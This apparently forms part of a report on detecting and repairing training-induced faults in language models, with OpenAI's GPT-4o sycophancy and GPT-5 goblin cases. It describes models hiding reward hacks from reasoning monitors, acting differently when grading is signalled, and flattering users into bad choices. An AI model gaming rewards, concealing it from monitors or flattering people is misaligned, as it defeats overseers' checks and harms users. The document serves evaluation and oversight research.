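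The run was small and not part of any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 36.4% is a share of the hacks, not of all answers. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, about 11 silent and 89 openly discussed. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs in the solutions, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 openly discussed, so silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled. A team that tracked only the vocabulary would have reported a large improvement while the fault was getting worse.

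In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the model stopped mentioning hacking because its reasoning was penalised. It doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since ordinary reinforcement learning makes any penalised text less likely.

Written reasoning can omit grader awareness in other models too. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Written reasoning can still help a team find a fault, but the team should judge a repair by the model's behavior.

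### Accepting or rejecting a repair

The team should write its acceptance tests before the repair begins and keep them out of training. Training on the test prompts would spoil the tests, and so would using the scores to choose between patches. If a patch that does nothing has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the team tries 20 such patches, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The team should choose the best patch on a separate set of prompts and run the acceptance tests only on that one. If it fails and training resumes, the team should write new tests.

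Google treats its monitors similarly. According to its report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company uses monitor signals to help harden its systems but avoids training models directly against them. A team can likewise use a failed acceptance test to look for the cause of the fault, without adding the failed prompts to the training data.

The acceptance tests need several kinds of prompt:

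1. New prompts of the same kind as the test that revealed the fault.
2. The same questions in the format, tone and subject matter of the stage where the fault arose. If it arose in SFT, the team can borrow templates and instructions from the SFT examples. If it arose from preference data, the team can imitate the conversations that raters saw.
3. Longer tasks in which the model uses tools, especially if all the feedback came from chat.
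4. Pairs of tasks that differ only in whether they contain signs of grading, such as a visible scoring script or a mention of an evaluation.

The second kind depends on knowing where the fault began, which the team can find out by testing the saved model from each stage. If the cause remains unknown, the team has to try a wide range of contexts and may still miss the important one. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that an exhaustive search is practical. They mention SURF, which uses the structure of the post-training data to look for unintended behaviour, as one way to narrow the search.

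Comparing the paired versions, with and without signs of grading, takes little effort, but a model may recognise both as tests. This is likely to become more common. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier Gemini models. Reviewing a sample of the model's real work helps, because none of it was written as a test. For a serious fault, a developer could also fine-tune at least two copies of the model to hold opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. This takes more work, and the result applies only to the kinds of task tested.

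For each kind of prompt, the team should compare the repaired model with the version before the patch to measure the improvement. They should also compare it with a model that never had the fault, to see what a complete repair would look like and whether the test itself causes some of the failures. If the model that never had the fault omits 5 hedges in 100 when prompts resemble code, the same rate in the repaired model is not evidence of a hidden fault.

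A suitable model for this comparison may not exist. The model saved before the faulty stage also lacks the useful training that came later, so it may differ for unrelated reasons. For a better comparison, a team can start from that saved model and repeat the later stages without the bad data. If this is too expensive at full size, the team can use a small model, as long as it originally showed the same fault.

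The team should also decide in advance how large a difference it will tolerate, and read enough answers to detect a difference of that size. It can then use the pattern of results to decide what to do next.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the model without the fault on every kind of prompt | The repair worked wherever the team looked | Accept it and keep the tests |
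| Good on the original kind of prompt, worse in contexts resembling the faulty stage | Conditional fault | Add correct examples in those contexts, then test in others |
| Good with signs of grading, worse without them | Behaviour depends on expected grading | Examine the reward and collect feedback on ordinary work |
| Better than before the patch but worse than the model without the fault everywhere | Low uptake | Strengthen the patch or restart from an earlier model |

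If Dubiński and colleagues' explanation is right, adding correct examples in the affected contexts should help, but they did not test this. The new examples could also move the fault into a narrower context, so the next test should use contexts they don't cover. If the same fault remains after several fixes, restarting is probably better, especially for an overoptimised model, which may not recover with further training.

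Even after the team accepts a repair, the suppressed fault could return after a later, unrelated stage, as the search skill did in the four-stage experiment by Wang and colleagues. The team should repeat the full set of tests after every later stage, including in the contexts where the repaired model did well. It should also replace some of the prompts each time, because later training data may contain the old ones.

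## Two production cases: flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in the GPT-5 models

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two faults that training introduced into ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 made the GPT-4o model flatter its users, and from November 2025 successive GPT-5 models mentioned goblins more and more often. In both cases people noticed something odd early. OpenAI withdrew the flattering model about five days after starting to release it, but the goblin mentions persisted in a new model five months after the company first counted them.

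### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o. Each update repeated post-training from a pretrained base model, using reinforcement learning with a weighted mix of rewards. The rewards covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec, and whether users liked it. Engineers tested many small changes separately before combining them into one model.

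The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially concluded that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers in their feedback, so the new reward probably also encouraged flattery directly.

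A made-up example shows how testing each change separately can miss this. Suppose the old mixture of rewards scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a candid one, and each of three changes shrinks that gap by 0.4 points. With any one change, flattery still scores 0.6 points lower. With all three, it scores 0.2 points higher, and reinforcement learning starts to encourage flattery.

The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual checks, ending with an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version.

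| Check | What it showed | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed prompts | Generally good results, but no release test tracked sycophancy | Supported it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | Overruled |
| Safety tests | Mainly covered harm by malicious users | Did not block it |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | Decided it |

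The A/B test helped OpenAI decide whether to release the model, but it was not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI's measures for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the same kind of feedback had helped to train the model.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

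OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to treat personality and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, let users opt in to an early trial, and give hands-on testing more weight.

A shortage of fresh human feedback did not cause this fault. The ratings came from people using the product, so their reach was probably good, and the new reward fed them directly into training, so their uptake was probably high. But users' standard seems to have been further from the Model Spec than the model was, which in the earlier recursion corresponds to a shared error above 1 or a large bias of the users' own. By contrast, OpenAI describes its expert testers as people who have internalised the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. Some of them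 sensed that the model had changed for the worse, but OpenAI launched it anyway, so the uptake of their feedback was zero.

### User ratings and expert review

People like being agreed with, which probably explains much of the difference between the two groups. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, in which 11 models endorsed users' actions on average 49% more often than people did. When members of an online forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a flattering model made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict, yet they preferred the flattering models.

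A thumbs-up captures that preference but not the later failure to apologize, which matters most to someone outside the conversation. OpenAI similarly said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Users also helped expose the fault, since OpenAI lists their feedback among the signals that led to the rollback. This need not be a contradiction, because a rating concerns one answer, while a complaint can describe how the assistant behaves across many. A team that collects both should read the complaints separately instead of turning all the feedback into a score.

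The expert review was vague. Some testers worried about the model's tone and style, but the review did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The public record also doesn't show whether the testers' judgement is reliable, because OpenAI has not said how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they have doubts about half of all updates, one correct warning is weak evidence of good judgement.

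A team in this position could ask the testers which written rule they think the model is breaking and test that rule directly. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but none of this work was part of the release process. OpenAI therefore had to weigh the testers' impression against A/B results without any numbers to support that impression.

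User demand again favoured flattery after OpenAI had reduced it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that people attached to GPT-4o complained when GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly restored the old model for paying users. In October he announced a version that could behave more like GPT-4o in the ways people had liked. Part of what they missed may have been harmless warmth, and OpenAI can't tell that apart from flattery by counting complaints.

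Flattery also has sources other than ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages in several model families, using other language models as judges. Overall sycophancy rose from the base model to the final one in every family. Two forms, validating the user and avoiding direct statements, rose sharply at SFT. Another, accepting the user's framing of a problem, was already present in the base models. A developer who removed user ratings from training would probably still see some sycophancy.

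### Flattery after the rollback

The rollback removed what the April update had added, but the GPT-4o that remained in use still flattered people. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast GPT-5 model 0.052 and the GPT-5 reasoning model 0.040. In training GPT-5, OpenAI had scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used that score as a reward.

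In early trials with real users, sycophancy was less common in the fast model's answers than in GPT-4o's, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. This is better evidence than the fixed test because it comes from a random sample of real answers. But the measurement was preliminary, and the card does not explain how OpenAI judged the sample. The method matters because training had rewarded a low sycophancy score.

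*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, acknowledges that subtler flattery was a large improvement on the obvious kind. But it warns that, in the longer term, training against one visible behaviour could teach a model to flatter people without their noticing. An evaluator can look for this by testing, for example, whether a model that has stopped praising people still endorses their bad plans.

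Some outside research suggests that related behaviour has improved. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. The non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

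*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations. It found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024, but that result covers many companies' models, so OpenAI's could still have improved.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user pressed for a preferred answer over five messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of 390 scenarios, close to the best result of 26.2%, while the worst model failed 64.4%. The researchers chose difficult scenarios, so these rates do not estimate how often ordinary users meet flattery, and they did not test GPT-4o. But 94% of the failures that their automated judge cited came after the model's first reply, so a test with only one message and one reply would miss most of them.

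They then told the models to put accuracy first. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on sycophancy fell to 3.1%, but it failed 15.5% of 110 separate scenarios that tested whether it responded properly to people's feelings and choices, up from 0.9%. With a prompt written to balance the two, it failed 8.2% of the sycophancy scenarios and became no colder than before, so a team that measured only sycophancy would have chosen the accuracy-first prompt. However, the researchers had tuned the balanced prompt to their own scoring rules.

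OpenAI was still working to reduce flattery in late 2026. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that on 29 October it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce excessively flattering language, mainly for its Free and Go plans. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a new Model Spec that drops most of the detailed style rules and lets tone adapt to each person's preferences, so some later changes in tone may be deliberate.

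OpenAI also doesn't always publish a sycophancy score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card for ChatGPT's new default models, includes tests for emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. The company may well test for sycophancy internally, as it promised in 2025, but outsiders can't track a single measure from GPT-4o to the present.

### How the goblins multiplied

The goblin habit was much less harmful, but it lasted through several models. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. OpenAI later reported that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

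The numbers did not seem especially alarming at the time. A rare word can still be rare after a 175% rise. Suppose "goblin" had gone from 1 in 10,000 answers to 2.75 in 10,000. A judge would have to read about 10,900 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, the judge would probably not object, because one "little goblin" in a metaphor breaks no obvious rule. The problem was how often the word appeared, which an engineer can count in logs but a judge can't see in one answer or in a comparison of two.

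The November count also identified the habit without identifying its cause. Whatever was rewarding the creatures stayed in place, and GPT-5.4 mentioned them much more often. That led to a second investigation, which went further:

1. Analysts looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful mentor who would acknowledge the world's strangeness. The rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times as high with this personality as without it. A fashion picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly.
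2. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and to see how the training rewards had scored them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to favour the creatures, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets.
3. They tracked the words during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, although training applied the reward only when the prompt was present.
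4. They searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing the two words. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, but most of the frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI concluded that the reward had taught the model the habit under one personality, that the habit had spread to others, and that reusing the model's answers as SFT data had strengthened it. This is an example of the loop described earlier, in which a model learns from its own selected outputs. The evidence for each step is good but indirect. OpenAI does not report repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, which would be a stronger test.

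It is also unclear how far the loop began with human judgement. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes the playful answers' high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account does not say whether people or a model judged them. Either way, the judges erred in the same direction as the drift, at least in conversations with the Nerdy personality. The people who noticed the goblins did not share that error. They were well placed to detect the problem once they could search the logs, but the first investigation led to no change in training, so their feedback had almost no effect until the second.

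### What OpenAI removed, and why GPT-5.5 still had it

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the training reward that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing creature words. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 then fell, which OpenAI attributes to retiring the personality.

That fall doesn't show that the model had improved. The Nerdy personality had produced two thirds of all goblin mentions in ChatGPT. If goblins had come up in Nerdy conversations only as often as in others, total mentions would have dropped by about 66% without any change to the model.

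The changes to training came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's employees noticed this as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. The company added an instruction to the prompt not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* notes that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

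The instruction suppressed the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction, for users who want the creature references back. The company's account ends with GPT-5.5, and no published count seems to cover later models, so it isn't known whether removing the reward and filtering the data worked.

### The two repairs compared

| | Flattery in GPT-4o | Goblins in the GPT-5 models |
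|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Expert testers, before the launch | Users and a safety researcher, after GPT-5.1 was released |
| First action on the fault | New system prompt after three days | Nerdy personality retired after about four months |
| Main repair | Return to the previous version after about five days | Reward removed and data filtered, for later models |
| Action in later training | Reward for low sycophancy in GPT-5, about three months later | None reported beyond the main repair |
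| Evidence afterwards | Large reduction in GPT-5, but flattery continues | No published counts after GPT-5.5 |

OpenAI could end the GPT-4o flattery episode quickly because it had kept a version from before the update. Restoring that version removed the new reward's effects, and OpenAI didn't first have to prove which of the combined changes was responsible. The GPT-5 models' goblin habit had built up over several releases, so going back to the last version without it would have meant losing months of other improvements, which a verbal tic hardly justified.

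The system prompts treated only the symptom in both cases, because a prompt leaves the learned habit in place. OpenAI's GPT-5 card describes such prompts as easy to change but less powerful than post-training. Pulipaka and colleagues found that prompts have large effects in newer models, so the difference in power may have narrowed.

OpenAI later removed what it believed was causing the goblins, but in GPT-5 it countered flattery by adding a reward that discouraged sycophancy. Such a reward can work even if some of the original pressure to flatter remains, but developers have to weight it correctly, because too much weight could make the model cold.

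Goblins are also much easier than flattery to filter out of training data, because a program can search for the word and a person can check doubtful cases, such as the frogs. No keyword identifies flattery. Pulipaka and colleagues cite research in which carefully filtered data still produced sycophancy, in both SFT and preference training, and they conclude that no fix at the training stage has yet been established. A developer should therefore start by searching the data if a keyword can find the fault, but will need judges who know the rule for a fault like flattery.

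### The limits of these accounts

Nearly everything known about the causes comes from OpenAI, which chose what to publish. It has not released the weights of the different rewards, the number of testers who objected, or a test of each GPT-4o change on its own. It published its explanation of the GPT-4o episode within a week of the rollback, so that explanation is an early assessment. Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of concealing features that made ChatGPT extremely agreeable in order to keep people using it. This is only an allegation, but it is a reason not to assume the flattery was accidental, as OpenAI says.

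Publicity also influenced what OpenAI disclosed and when. According to Mother Jones, the company explained the goblins one day after *Wired* reported the odd instruction in OpenAI's coding tool.

The two cases are poor evidence of how often later feedback makes earlier drift worse. Outsiders easily noticed both faults because the flattery was annoying and the goblins were funny. A gradual loss of hedging would have attracted less attention. The cases also leave out successful corrections, because faults that developers fix before release rarely become news.

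More cases may become available. Pearl (2026) reports in *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* that OpenAI introduced a framework in September 2026 for publishing reports of misaligned behaviour sooner, whether or not it has fully explained or fixed the problem. It released six reports at the same time. The company still decides which incidents to report, but publishing them before the outcome is known should make the record depend less on which problems were resolved successfully.
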